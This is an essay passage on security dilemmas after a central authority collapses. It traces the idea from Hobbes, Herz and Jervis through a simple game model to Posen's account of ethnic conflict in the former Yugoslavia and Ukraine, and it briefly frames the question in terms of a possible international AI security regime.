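# Emerging Anarchy: Security Dilemmas When a Central Authority Fails, from Collapsing Empires to a Global AI Security Regime

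## What is a security dilemma, and why can the loss of a central authority create one?

In a security dilemma, what one party does to be safer makes others feel less safe, and their response leaves the first party less safe too. The idea comes from international relations, where scholars use it to explain why states that want only to keep what they have still arm against each other and sometimes go to war. The dilemma arises where no higher power protects the parties, so it can also arise when a central authority that once protected them fails. Posen (1993), in *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, applied the idea to the peoples of the former Yugoslavia and Soviet Union, some of whom fought as the old states broke up while others did not. He called their condition "emerging anarchy".

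The same question has begun to matter for artificial intelligence (AI). Under several proposals, states would set up an AI security regime, an international arrangement that limits or monitors dangerous AI development and responds to violations. States that came to depend on such a regime would give up some of their own means of protection, and might scramble to get them back if it weakened or broke up. No such regime exists, so any account of how one would collapse has to be based on the proposals, formal models and what states did when earlier arms agreements failed.

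In this literature, anarchy means the absence of any authority above the parties, not disorder. Two states with no common government live in anarchy even if their border is quiet, but a rioting city does not if its police and courts still work. A central authority is a body that can enforce rules and protect those under it, as an imperial government does. A council that issues rules but cannot enforce them is not a central authority. Emerging anarchy is the condition of groups whose central authority is collapsing or has just collapsed.

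### From Hobbes to Herz and Butterfield

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes had already described most of the mechanism in *Leviathan* (1651). He began from the premise that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest is strong enough to kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. Anyone who plants or builds something must therefore expect others to join forces and take it, and the taker then faces the same danger. Hobbes called the resulting distrust "diffidence". He thought the most reasonable response was "anticipation", which meant mastering other people by force or trickery until nobody was strong enough to be a threat.

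So fear alone can produce attack. But Hobbes did not think that fear was ever alone. He gave competition and glory as causes of quarrel beside it, and he noted that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their security requires. Their presence changes the position of everybody else, since those who would happily live within modest bounds cannot survive for long by only defending themselves. (That last step assumes that defence is weak, an assumption which later writers turned into a variable.)

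Hobbes defined war as any period in which people are clearly willing to fight, so people who are armed and afraid can be at war even when no one is fighting. He compared this to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. He did not claim that the whole world had ever lived this way, but he used civil war among people who had once lived under a peaceful government to show what life would be like without a common power. In a later chapter of *Leviathan*, he argued that the commonwealth dissolves when the sovereign's forces have been defeated and can no longer protect anyone. Each person may then protect himself as he sees fit. A defeated monarch may keep his right to rule, but his subjects' duty to obey can end when he no longer protects them.

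Rulers of states have no common power over them either, and Hobbes compared them to gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. Yet he thought states escape the misery that individuals suffer without a common power, because their subjects can keep working behind the forts and garrisons.

The term "security dilemma" dates from *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950). The political scientist John Herz was writing about a world split into two blocs under the atomic bomb, but he held that the dilemma was as old as human society. In his account, it appears wherever groups live side by side with no higher unity to organise them. Each group worries that the others may attack, dominate or annihilate it, so it acquires power. This makes the others less secure and drives them to prepare for the worst. Since nobody in such a world ever feels entirely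 secure, the cycle continues. Herz wrote of "men, or groups, or their leaders", not only of states, which is why the idea could later be applied to ethnic groups inside a broken empire.

In the same year, the English historian Herbert Butterfield approached the problem by considering how wars look in retrospect. People in the middle of a fight see only the enemy's sins. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, Butterfield (1950) observed that a historian writing much later often finds two parties who were each half in the right, one perhaps too wilful and the other perhaps too proud, and behind them a "terrible predicament" that set them at cross-purposes. He did not excuse either side. He granted that perfect saints would hardly have fought, but he thought ordinary greed and wilfulness were enough to produce situations that nobody can manage. His account thus puts slightly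 more weight on human failings than Herz's, which relies almost entirely on concern for safety.

### Jervis's two variables

Most neighbouring states are at peace most of the time, which is puzzling if anarchy breeds fear. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked, "why are we not all dead?" He defined the dilemma more narrowly than Herz did, as the problem that much of what one state does to protect itself leaves other states less safe. Bars on a householder's windows alarm only burglars, but before the First World War, any navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open also threatened every state with a coast to raid, trade to intercept or colonies to cut off. Jervis argued that two things determine how severe the dilemma is.

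One factor is the offence–defence balance, meaning whether attacking or defending is the more effective way to use the forces available. This depends partly on cost. Where defence is cheaper, a state can answer its neighbour's build-up with a smaller one, the neighbour's reply will be smaller again, and the arms race levels off. If each reply is half the size of what provoked it, an initial addition of 100 units of arms leads to no more than 200 in all. If each reply has to be larger than the last, the arms race never levels off.

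The other question is whether a side gains by striking first with the forces it already has, which determines what happens in a crisis. A side attacks preemptively when it believes the other is about to attack. It attacks preventively when it expects the other to become stronger later, so that it has only a temporary advantage, which strategists call a window. Posen explained why an offensive advantage encourages both kinds of attack. It rewards whoever moves first once war looks likely, and it makes even a small, temporary lead in numbers look like a chance of victory.

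Jervis finds something close to a controlled comparison in the outbreak of war in 1914. On land, both sides believed that whoever moved first could drive deep enough to disrupt the other's mobilisation, so the armies rushed to attack. At sea, everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications ruled out a quick knock-out blow, so each navy began the war prepared to defend. One case cannot prove the theory, but the governments, the crisis and the quarrels were the same on land and at sea, so these usual rival explanations cannot account for the difference. The case also shows that the armies acted on what they believed about the advantage of attacking, even though the belief was wrong. Trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage on land, which the generals learned only after they had attacked.

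Jervis's other variable is whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. This can be hard. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said between the wars that a weapon was offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you were looking at. Anti-aircraft weapons have to wait for the enemy to come to them, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences over the battlefield. Still, fixed guns and forts cannot occupy territory, and most nations at the interwar disarmament conferences could agree that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. Where the distinction holds, peaceful states can recognise each other by the weapons they buy, get warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive ones, and agree to ban those weapons.

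Putting the two variables together gave Jervis four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | Doubly dangerous: states that want only safety behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but states may all be tolerably safe at once |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get warning | Doubly stable |

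He thought most periods of history come closest to the top right-hand cell. Judged by what its leaders believed, Europe before 1914 resembles the top left one, but he suggested that it would have belonged in the bottom right one had they understood their own technology. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with his remark, a few pages earlier, that nobody could have distinguished offence from defence in the weapons and strategies of that period. The example is better evidence that the defence had the advantage than that the two postures were easy to tell apart.

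Jervis thought it helps leaders to understand the security dilemma. Those who do not see that their arms alarm others will take a neighbour's alarm as proof of bad intentions. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that any nation that felt threatened by the new NATO treaty should recall the Biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. Posen was more pessimistic. He argued that leaders often miss the problem, and that seeing it often makes no difference because their situation compels them to take the same steps. Understanding the dilemma can also mislead leaders. Jervis observed that British leaders, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom fair treatment would satisfy.

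### What an authority contributes: a game with two groups

A simple game shows how the loss of an authority can create a security dilemma. Two neighbouring groups each choose whether to restrain themselves or to arm, without knowing the other's choice. Each group's payoffs are as follows.

| | Neighbour restrains | Neighbour arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Group restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **Group arms** | 3 | 2 |

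The payoffs are ordered as in the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau that Jervis used. If all the hunters keep to their posts, they catch the stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Neither group here wants to dominate the other. Each prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and would arm only for fear of being unarmed beside an armed neighbour.

The group's trust, p, is the probability it assigns to its neighbour showing restraint. If the group restrains itself, its average payoff is 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p. If it arms, its average payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. The group therefore restrains itself when 4p is at least 2 + p, or when p is at least 2/3.

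Suppose an authority rules both groups and can punish either one for arming. The expected penalty for arming, e, is the chance that the authority catches and punishes a group multiplied by the severity of the punishment. Arming is now worth 2 + p − e, and the threshold falls to (2 − e)/3, which is 1/3 when e = 1. A group with p = 0.5 thinks its neighbour is as likely to arm as not, and restraint is worth 2 to it. With e = 1, arming is worth only 1.5, so the group restrains itself. If the authority disappears, arming is worth 2.5 and the group arms, even though its trust and aims have not changed.

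This can happen before the authority disappears. At p = 0.5, a group is evenly balanced between arming and not arming when e = 0.5, the point at which the government has lost half its power to punish. Trust will also soon fall, because each group's leaders can make the same calculation for the other group. Once they see that a frightened neighbour has reason to arm, an estimate of 0.5 is too high. Jervis described the same process among the hunters, where voicing a suspicion makes others more likely to defect, which makes the suspicion more reasonable.

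A central authority protects as well as punishes. Suppose that in the game it guarantees help to a restrained group whose neighbour arms, raising the group's payoff in that case from 0 to 1. The guarantee alone lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. A penalty of the same size lowers it further, because the guarantee helps only if the neighbour arms. Together, a penalty of 1 and a guarantee of 1 lower the threshold to zero, so the group restrains itself however little it trusts its neighbour. When such an authority collapses, the group, which never needed to trust its neighbour before, suddenly needs to be two-thirds confident that its neighbour will show restraint.

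The confidence a group needs before it will stay unarmed depends heavily on how bad the worst case is. If being caught unarmed means destruction, with a payoff of −4 instead of 0, restraint is worth 8p − 4 and the threshold without an authority rises to 6/7. A group that is 80 per cent sure of its neighbour's good faith will still arm. Jervis regarded the fear of being caught unarmed as the strongest driver of the dilemma, and thought that international life is less brutal than Hobbes's state of nature largely because states are harder to kill than people. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had revealed its intentions. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not wait, and its foreign minister, Metternich, claimed a right to interfere in the affairs of smaller neighbours. A party that can survive a betrayal can let the other side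 move first and then respond, but the game excludes this option because both sides choose at the same time.

Jervis's two variables work by changing these payoffs. If the neighbour's new weapons are clearly useful only for defence, they don't lower the payoff of a group that stays unarmed. The group then gets 4 whether or not the neighbour arms, without needing a central authority to secure this payoff.

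The game also has only two players, while an empire usually leaves more than two groups behind. If a group has five neighbours, judges each of them independently, and suffers the full loss when any one of them arms, it needs to be about 92 per cent sure that each will not arm to reach the same two-thirds confidence that none will. Having more neighbours can instead reduce the danger if they will come to a victim's aid. Jervis thought that no state would want an army if all had complete faith in collective security, but that the dilemma becomes insoluble where each state expects many others to join in an attack on it.

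The game's payoffs also stay fixed, while in a real collapse some groups gain strength faster than others. A group may trust its neighbour today but fear what that neighbour will be able to do in five years. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a promise made now may offer little protection by then. Theorists of war call this inability to make credible promises the commitment problem. It can lead a group to launch a preventive attack before its neighbour grows stronger, which the game cannot represent because its players can arm but not strike.

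Finally, some groups do want to expand. If the payoff for arming against a restrained neighbour rises from 3 to 5, exploiting the neighbour beats living in peace with it, and the Stag Hunt becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Without an authority, such a group arms whatever it expects its neighbour to do, and a penalty of 1 will restrain it only if it is certain that the neighbour will also hold back. When the authority goes, a greedy group and a frightened one may both arm, and a neighbour who sees only the weapons cannot tell which it faces.

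## How does Posen explain violence after an empire collapses?

Posen wanted to explain why some neighbours fought after communist rule ended and others did not. By early 1993, Serbs and Slovenians had fought one short clash, while Serbs, Croats and Bosnian Muslims were in open war. Armenians and Azeris looked set for a long war of attrition, and Russians and Ukrainians were getting along fairly well. Posen looked at the military position in which a collapse leaves each group, because that varies a great deal from place to place. He objected that a common explanation, the release of age-old hatreds, did not account for these differences.

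Posen started from realism, the school of international relations which holds that states with no authority above them must put their security first. He argued that the groups left behind by an empire must do the same, even though many of them lack most of the attributes of a state. In one respect they are worse off than established states, because they must build a government from what remains of the old one while worrying about their neighbours.

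Such a group, he wrote, has to ask whether a neighbouring group is dangerous, how dangerous it is, whether the danger will grow or shrink, and whether it has to act at once. The answers strongly influence the chances of war, and Posen thought that imperial collapse tends to make all of them alarming. Collapse makes offensive and defensive forces hard to tell apart and gives attackers the advantage, which are Jervis's two conditions for a severe dilemma. It also creates windows of opportunity and vulnerability, because the new states gain strength at different speeds.

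### Solidarity as a military threat

Established states can judge each other partly by their tanks and aircraft, but new groups have few of either. They can raise infantry quickly and add whatever heavier equipment they inherit or seize, so their strength depends mostly on how many people will fight and how committed they are. To judge a neighbour, a leader therefore looks at how united it is and how it has fought in the past.

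Posen noted that soldiers and scholars have treated national identity as a source of fighting power since the French Revolution fielded politically motivated mass armies. People who share a strong identity cooperate more easily, which makes their group stronger than a less cohesive one. He concluded that the "groupness" of the peoples emerging from an empire gives each of them an inherent offensive capability.

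Posen argued that the armies of Finland, Sweden and Switzerland would have had considerable offensive power against a country of similar size with similar weapons, especially if their soldiers were highly motivated. Analysts often describe these armies as defensive because they rely on infantry more than on armour, but Posen thought they looked harmless because their most plausible enemy was the Soviet Union. His examples of highly motivated infantry were the Germans and French in 1914, the Chinese and North Vietnamese who fought the Americans, and the Iranians who fought Iraq.

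These examples show that committed infantry will attack, but not that it will succeed. The French infantry of 1914 had offensive spirit, yet its attacks mostly failed. Solidarity also helps people defend their homes. Defense Priorities, an American foreign-policy think tank, lists the "enduring advantages of defensive warfare, especially when infused with nationalism" among the lessons of the war in Ukraine. This weakens Posen's claim that cohesion is offensive in itself. It is a weaker objection to his claim that neighbours cannot tell what cohesion is for, since unity would help a group both attack and defend.

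Leaders who must defend their group for the first time, and who know how often group identity has accompanied war, will doubt that a neighbour's identity is benign. They might find some reassurance in the fact that nationalism is usually exclusive. As Posen put it, the French do not generally want to turn Germans into French people. But he also thought that a group's drive for security can become strong enough to produce near-genocidal behaviour towards its neighbours.

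In a footnote, Posen explained why he treated this as a question about capabilities, although it sounds like one about intentions. Once anarchy emerges, leaders have to concentrate on what their neighbours could do. They ask whether a neighbouring group has the cohesion, morale and martial spirit to attack if its own leaders called on it to. Even a friendly neighbour can therefore seem threatening simply because it is united.

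Leaders judge another group mainly by how it behaved the last time nobody restrained it. Posen gave several reasons why their judgment is likely to be harsher than the truth. The old regime probably suppressed or distorted the record of earlier rivalries to strengthen its own rule. The groups passed on their memories by word of mouth, and the stories became exaggerated because few people could check them. Because these histories are mostly oral, each group also has trouble finding out how the other remembers the same events. The first written accounts come from local politicians' speeches, which are meant to win supporters in a struggle for power, and these politicians gain by making the past frightening.

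In Posen's account, a group needs solidarity to defend itself, so its leaders try to strengthen that solidarity. They have propagandists write a politicised history and direct the mass media to spread it, and journalists may magnify the danger when they report current events. The neighbouring group notices and does the same, so all the groups "arm" at once, ideologically as well as militarily.

This makes reassurance very difficult. A state with a modern army can show that it is peaceful by buying fortifications instead of tanks, but a group whose main weapon is its unity can look less threatening only by weakening the unity it relies on to survive.

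### Islands, small bands and ceasefires

Whether attackers have the advantage usually depends on technology and geography. Posen mostly set technology aside. It affects all the parties to a rivalry alike, and even in the rare cases where it clearly favoured one form of fighting, soldiers and statesmen often failed to notice. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, gives a striking example from the years before the First World War. The French commander Ferdinand Foch claimed that faster-firing guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attacked 1,000 and everyone fired once a minute, he reasoned, the attackers had a margin of 1,000 bullets a minute, and if everyone fired ten times a minute the margin rose to 10,000. (The sum leaves out the fact that defenders can fire from behind cover at men crossing open ground.)

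Posen thought geography mattered most when empires collapse, though it affects some groups far more than others. People move around within an empire, so when it breaks up, pockets of one group may be surrounded by another. Posen called these pockets "islands". They may be too far apart to help one another, too small to hold out against the surrounding population, and vulnerable to blockade or siege. Their kin in the main territory may come to believe that only a fast offensive can save the islands. So a group may plan to invade even if it only wants to keep its people alive.

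Posen added in another footnote that the surrounding people may see the island as a fifth column for the group outside and decide that they must control, repress or expel its inhabitants. Doing so would confirm the fears of the island's kin. This can happen even if both sides are rational, because the island really is vulnerable and really could help an invader.

Posen called geography "a variable, not a constant". An island may be large, economically self-sufficient and easy to defend, or its kin may have a nearby state strong enough to rescue it later. Each group may have islands inside the other's territory, so that both hold hostages. The island's kin may also have nuclear weapons with which to punish an attack. In any of these cases, the kin may be able to protect the island without invading, which is how Posen explains why some mixed regions stay calm.

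Mixed settlement also gives attackers an advantage in individual towns and villages. Attackers often aim to expand the area where only their own people live by driving others out, and small forces with machine guns and mortars can terrify unarmed civilians into fleeing. Posen suggested that such forces do not stay home to protect their own people because they are too few to defend all the villages at risk. If 60 fighters spread out over 20 villages, each village gets three defenders, but together they can attack a village with three defenders at odds of twenty to one.

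The bands that do this are small and fanatical, so political leaders can't easily control them but can easily deny responsibility for what they do. The victims' side sees its worst fears confirmed. A few people can therefore start a conflict that most people on both sides would have avoided. Posen noted that almost every society has some people willing to use violence, but he regarded the rapid appearance of organised violent bands as a sure sign of trouble. He considered their presence or absence a key factor in whether groups avoid war.

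This part of the argument relies less purely on fear than the rest. A fanatic who wants to clear a valley of its inhabitants may be acting out of hatred or greed, which would make him a predator, someone who attacks for gain rather than from fear. Frightened neighbours may then respond as Posen describes, but the security dilemma did not cause the first attack. The collapse contributed by removing the police who could have stopped it.

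Posen thought that international diplomacy made matters worse. The United Nations had not been able to anticipate conflicts or give credible guarantees beforehand, so it usually arrived after the fighting had started and negotiated a ceasefire. He argued that warring parties generally accept a ceasefire either because one has won and is happy with its gains while the other fears losing more, or because both are exhausted and want a rest. In the first case, peacekeepers end up protecting the winner's conquests and giving them some legitimacy. In the second, both sides get time to recover. A leader who expects this has a reason to take as much land as possible before the diplomats arrive.

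The political scientist Steve Saideman, who was developing his own version of the ethnic security dilemma at the same time, criticized Posen's as too military in Duck of Minerva's *Ethnic Security Dilemma Regrets* (2015). He thought groups mainly compete for control of the government, because its means of coercion are the greatest threat to any of them, and that highly mixed groups may hold back because they are so exposed.

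### Windows and the race to build a state

After a collapse, each group must estimate its current strength relative to its neighbours and guess what it will be later. The estimates differ because the new states form at different speeds. Each group must choose leaders, collect taxes, and organise a police force and an army. Weapons, foreign currency, raw materials and factories remain wherever the old regime left them, and some groups held a privileged position in the old system. The groups furthest along in forming a state have an immediate military advantage.

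An advantage creates a window only when the group that holds it expects to lose it. Such a group has a reason to settle its disputes by force while it still can. Posen pointed out that a group that expects to stay ahead, for instance because it is much more numerous, can wait.

Posen gave no numbers, but a simple calculation illustrates his logic. Suppose a group values the safety of its stranded kin at 1 and their loss at 0, and that fighting a war subtracts 0.2 whatever the result. If it attacks today, it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so attacking is worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If it waits, there is a probability q that its neighbour will force a war later, when the group's chance of winning will have fallen to 40 per cent. Otherwise there is no war and its kin stay safe. Waiting is then worth (1 − q) + q(0.4 − 0.2), or 1 − 0.8q, so the group will attack if it thinks the chance of a later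 war is above 62.5 per cent.

If the group's chance of winning stayed at 70 per cent, waiting would be worth 1 − 0.5q, which is never less than 0.5, so the group would have no reason to attack early however pessimistic it was. The danger comes from the closing window combined with the fear of a later war. The frightening histories add to that fear by raising a group's estimate of q.

A greater offensive advantage makes the window more dangerous. Posen cites Van Evera, who explained that when attacking is easy, a small change in the ratio of forces greatly changes how much territory each side can take. If the same decline in relative strength cut the group's later chance of winning to 20 per cent instead of 40, waiting would be worth only 1 − q, and the group would attack once it thought a later war more likely than not. Van Evera added that governments become more secretive when attacking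 is easy, because information about their plans and forces is more useful to an enemy. Posen did not discuss this secrecy, but it would leave frightened neighbours with even less evidence for reassessing their fears.

Only one side can actually be better off fighting early, but Posen thought the calculation involves so many uncertain factors that several groups may each believe they are stronger now than they will be later. The more potential allies there are, the easier it is to miscalculate, because a group may expect friends abroad to help it or think that its enemy's friends are busy for the moment.

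The most immediate temptation is to seize arms depots. Weapons may be scarce because of embargoes, lack of money or poor access to the outside world, so even a small store can matter a great deal. Suppose two groups have 1,000 rifles each and an abandoned army depot between them holds 500 more. Whichever group takes the depot will have 1,500 rifles to the other's 1,000, so a group that holds back may end up 500 behind. Posen observed that poorly armed groups will want the weapons most, but that better armed groups also have a strong incentive to take them and widen their lead.

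Captured weapons also add directly to the captor's strength. If the old regime conscripted men from every group, veterans on all sides know which weapons to look for, how to move them, and how to use them immediately. Strategists call this high cumulativity, meaning that each gain makes the next one easier, and Posen noted that it has often led states to attack preventively. Van Evera's account of preemption helps explain why weapons depots are so dangerous. He held that the incentive to move first depends on whether a side can act in secret, how much its action changes the balance of forces, and how much territory the new balance allows it to conquer or defend. A night raid on a lightly guarded depot can create a strong incentive on all three counts.

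Another window opens when great powers and international organisations are distracted, because they can handle only a few crises at a time. Posen remarked that anyone with a shortwave radio could learn which crises were occupying them, so a group that feared intervention might attack while they were busy elsewhere. He conceded that windows may also tempt people who want to expand for other reasons.

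The idea of a closing window has remained central to Posen's thinking, and in *Putin's Preventive War* he applied it to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, real advantages in striking first are very rare, but states often imagine that they have them. Posen's explanation can accommodate this, because a group acts on what it believes about the balance. But it means that predicting an attack requires knowing how leaders judge their position, as well as what that position is on the map.

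### How much agitation does it take?

Posen argued that the strategic problems operate regardless of a group's internal politics, and that "very little nationalist rabble-rousing" is needed to create a very dangerous situation. He was answering the many analysts of ethnic conflict who blame the nature of particular identities, or new leaders who play "the nationalist card" to hold on to power.

Posen's mechanisms suggest how an agitator can help bring about violence without persuading most people to hate anyone. He only has to make them doubt that they are safe when there is no longer a government to prove him wrong. An inflammatory newspaper story may raise a group's estimate of the chance of war only a little, but that can be enough if attacking already seems almost as safe as waiting. Neighbouring groups also hear the speech a politician gives to win a local election, and they take it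 as a sign of growing military strength.

Posen includes agitators in his explanation, treating politicians' speeches and propagandists' histories as responses to insecurity that then increase it. This makes his view difficult to distinguish from its rival, because a leader who stirs up fear to protect his own position will give much the same speeches as one who is sincerely preparing his people to defend themselves. The order of events helps somewhat. If the campaign of fear began while the central authority could still protect everyone, insecurity is a less convincing explanation for it.

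Roe (2002), in *Misperception and ethnic conflict*, argued that Posen overstated how far anarchy determines what leaders do. In Roe's view, anarchy forces leaders to keep judging other people's intentions, but they need not conclude that those intentions are hostile. He saw the security dilemma as essentially Butterfield's tragedy, in which two parties that mean each other no harm fight because each misreads the other. Roe thought they could escape if they understood their predicament, but Posen doubted this.

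Roe also distinguished between security needs that only seem to conflict and needs that really do. He used "required insecurity" for cases in which one party can be safe only if another is not. Posen's islands can easily become such a case. If the only way to protect a stranded population is to occupy the land around it, the people who live on that land are right to feel threatened. Policies meant to correct false beliefs would therefore do little to reassure them.

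### The nuclear exception

Technology matters in Posen's account when both groups inherit nuclear weapons, because a group's cohesion then has much less military importance. To win a nuclear war, an attacker would need to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they could be used (a counterforce attack), and patriotic infantry would not help with that. Each group therefore has less reason to fear its neighbour's nationalism.

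A state with nuclear weapons can also protect distant islands of its kin by threatening to punish anyone who harms them. Posen thought such a threat would be more credible coming from the state that represents the victims, since it would be defending the status quo. A group that can protect its islands this way doesn't have to invade early, and its window matters less.

Posen even thought that a group might gain some protection from nuclear weapons it did not control. In Ukraine, he argued, the chance that Ukrainians would seize the former Soviet weapons on their soil in a crisis gave Russia a reason to be cautious. This fits poorly with his account of conventional arms depots, where the prospect of a seizure encourages others to get there first. A strong neighbour might likewise attack before the nuclear weapons changed hands. Posen accepted that an attempted seizure would be a new kind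 of nuclear crisis. He expected the parties to be as prudent as nuclear powers had been in the Cold War, but he had no precedent to support this.

Posen did not claim that nuclear weapons end all fighting. He noted that nuclear powers in the Cold War tended to solve their security problems with conventional forces when they could.

### What outsiders can do

Posen's policy advice follows from the four questions. To reduce the chance of war, outsiders should find out which groups fear for their physical safety, why they do, and what military options they have. They should then try to make those groups feel less threatened and make windows less tempting. He doubted they would succeed. Outside powers rarely have major interests at stake in a regional dispute, so their promises to intervene on humanitarian grounds are seldom believable. Vague commitments will not make a vulnerable group feel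 safe and will probably not deter those who want to repress it. Posen made an exception for conflicts that affect powerful states' own security.

Posen's cheapest proposal is for groups drifting towards conflict to discuss their past relations, reconcile their accounts where they can, and re-examine domestic policies that revive bitter memories. Private foundations could pay for this without government involvement. Posen did not expect a few conferences to undo generations of hateful history and recent propaganda, but he thought the attempt was worth making because it would cost so little.

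He also suggested that outside powers could threaten to do nothing, by announcing that a new state that abuses a minority and then starts losing a war against that minority and its allies will find little sympathy abroad. This threat is easier to believe than a promise to send troops because carrying it out takes almost no effort. Posen noted that outsiders would need a reliable way to detect mistreatment. He did not discuss the risk that announcing when they will stand aside would show the minority's allies when they can invade without outside opposition, and give them a motive to exaggerate or provoke abuses.

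A tougher option is to give the weaker side material help, including weapons. Posen thought liberal democracies would find this politically difficult even when their motives were humanitarian. It is also hard to judge what kind of help, and how much, will let a group defend itself without enabling it to attack, and his own argument about infantry and cohesion implies that neighbours may not be able to tell whether the help is defensive. He still thought that threatening to arm one side could give outside powers considerable diplomatic leverage.

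Posen's most unusual advice concerned nuclear weapons. Against the effort to remove them from the successor states as fast as possible, he wanted the West to hold Ukraine to a steady withdrawal over the longest period that the START I arms reduction treaty allowed, because nuclear weapons can protect the weak from the strong. He doubted that security guarantees could replace them. The American guarantee to West Germany was credible, he pointed out, mainly because of elaborate measures to make it so, including stationing more than 300,000 troops and thousands of tactical nuclear weapons there. Even then, the allies argued endlessly about whether to believe it.

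Posen expected that in many cases no combination of weapons, promises and reassurance would make every neighbouring group feel safe, and war would be likely. The fighting would then confirm and intensify the fears that had caused it. Its brutality would tempt outsiders to step in, but he thought their peace efforts would fail unless they dealt realistically with those fears. In most cases, that would mean keeping large numbers of troops and a great deal of equipment there for a very long time. Three years later, in *Military Responses to Refugee Disasters* (1996), he similarly warned that using military power to deal with refugee crises would often be difficult both politically and militarily.

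## Have Posen's two cases, Yugoslavia and Ukraine, borne him out?

Posen applied his argument to two pairs of neighbours, Croats and Serbs, and Russians and Ukrainians. He already knew the outcome in Yugoslavia when he set out to explain it, so that case can show that his account fits the events but can hardly show that it predicts them. He made a forecast about Ukraine, gave his reasons and listed the changes that would worry him, and events since then have tested that forecast.

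### The Serbian window

Serbs and Croats had reason to fear each other's unity because of what happened the last time nobody restrained them. During the Second World War, Nazi Germany put the Ustashe, a Croatian fascist movement, in power in Croatia, and the Ustashe murdered many Serb civilians. Posen cited an estimate that 487,000 Serbs and 207,000 Croats died, out of roughly a million deaths in Yugoslavia. He named the Chetniks, Serbian nationalist fighters, among the most aggressive killers of Croats. Communist Yugoslavia later gave most men military training and spread infantry weapons widely across the country. Croats also remembered 1971, when the communists purged Croatian leaders who wanted more autonomy.

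Posen described a sequence of moves that each side could read as a threat. Between 1987 and 1990, Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, ended the self-government of two Serbian provinces, Kosovo and Vojvodina. In the spring of 1990, Croatia reclassified its Serbs as a minority instead of a constituent nation, asked them for a loyalty oath and planned to replace Serbian police officers with Croats. It offered the Serbs no cultural autonomy. In August, Serbs in the Dalmatia region held a referendum on autonomy and defended it with armed roadblocks. By October, the Yugoslav army had begun to impound the heavy weapons of Croatia's territorial defence, a reserve force. Croatia hurried to arm itself and declared independence in June 1991.

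The impounded weapons widened a Serbian advantage that Posen thought could not last. Yugoslavia had almost twice as many Serbs as Croats, but Croatia was slightly richer, had natural allies in the Bosnian Muslims and seemed better at winning friends abroad. International recognition would probably make it stronger. The Serbs in Croatia lived in scattered enclaves that Serbia could rescue only by an offensive, and an independent Bosnia would make that far harder. Serbia therefore had a reason to fight early.

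Posen had to explain why the Croats did not wait, although they had a military reason to. He thought the memory of 1971 and the army's preparations probably convinced them that Serbia would soon arrest or kill their leaders. They also seem to have overestimated how much Germany would help them. Serbian propagandists stressed the same German connection, so overestimating German help could encourage Croatia to secede and Serbia to strike before the help arrived.

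Posen's date for the army's order to disarm Croatia's territorial defence matters here, because later histories of the break-up usually put the order in May 1990, as the new Croatian government was taking office and three months before the referendum. If so, the army disarmed Croatia before the government had done much to anyone, although Serbs may already have been alarmed by its election campaign. Taking an opponent's weapons while one still can fits Posen's idea of a window better than it fits a spiral in which each side responds to the other.

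### Frightened people or frightening leaders?

Posen's critics doubt that fear between the two peoples came first. Gagnon (1995), in *Ethnic Conflict as an Intra-Group Phenomenon*, complained that scholars look for the causes of ethnic conflict almost entirely in relations between groups, when the decisive struggle may be within one of them, especially among its elites. In his article on Serbia in *International Security*, he argued that conservatives in the Serbian leadership were losing ground to reformers in the 1980s. By provoking ethnic conflict, they could shift the debate from economic and political reform to whether Serbs would survive.

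Other scholars have told similar stories about other places. Fearon and Laitin (2000), in *Violence and the Social Construction of Ethnic Identity*, reviewed books on ethnic violence and found that the most common account was of elites provoking large-scale violence to gain or keep power. This finding describes what scholars have written, and the review could cover only cases that someone had thought worth a book.

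The order of events favours Gagnon. Milošević began his campaign in 1987, when Yugoslavia still had a working federal army and police. He also helped to destroy the central authority whose absence is supposed to explain the fear. Once his allies controlled Kosovo, Vojvodina and Montenegro as well as Serbia, he could count on four of the eight votes in the federal presidency, so the other republics had less reason to trust that body. Posen's defenders can reply that Serbs saw the collapse coming, since the dictator Tito had died in 1980 and the communist party was weakening. But even then, Milošević's ambition caused part of the anarchy.

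The campaign of fear may not have persuaded many people. Mueller (2000), in *The Banality of "Ethnic War"*, pointed out that in 1990 the party of Franjo Tudjman, Croatia's nationalist leader, won 69 per cent of the seats with 42 per cent of the vote, and that fewer than a quarter of Croatia's Serbs voted for their own nationalist party. In a poll across Yugoslavia that summer and autumn, 61 per cent of respondents completely rejected the idea that every Yugoslav nation should have its own state, and only 16 per cent completely agreed with it. The poll is weaker evidence than it looks, because a Serb who was terrified of an independent Croatia would also have rejected the idea.

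When the war began, half of Serbia's reservists obeyed the order to report for duty, and in Belgrade only 15 per cent did. In one city the army expected two or three thousand men and only two came. At least 150,000 young men emigrated or went into hiding. People can fear for their kin across a border without being willing to die for them, but these men were not the highly motivated infantry that Posen's argument about group solidarity depends on.

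Politicians had to find other fighters, so they recruited football hooligans, gangsters and prisoners, whom they paid largely in loot. A United Nations commission counted at least 83 irregular groups in Croatia and Bosnia, with 36,000 to 66,000 members in all. The Serbian journalist Miloš Vasić estimated that the independent groups were 80 per cent common criminals and 20 per cent fanatical nationalists. In the Bosnian town of Višegrad, a local man named Milan Lukić and some fifteen armed companions drove out 14,500 Muslims and silenced Serbs who objected.

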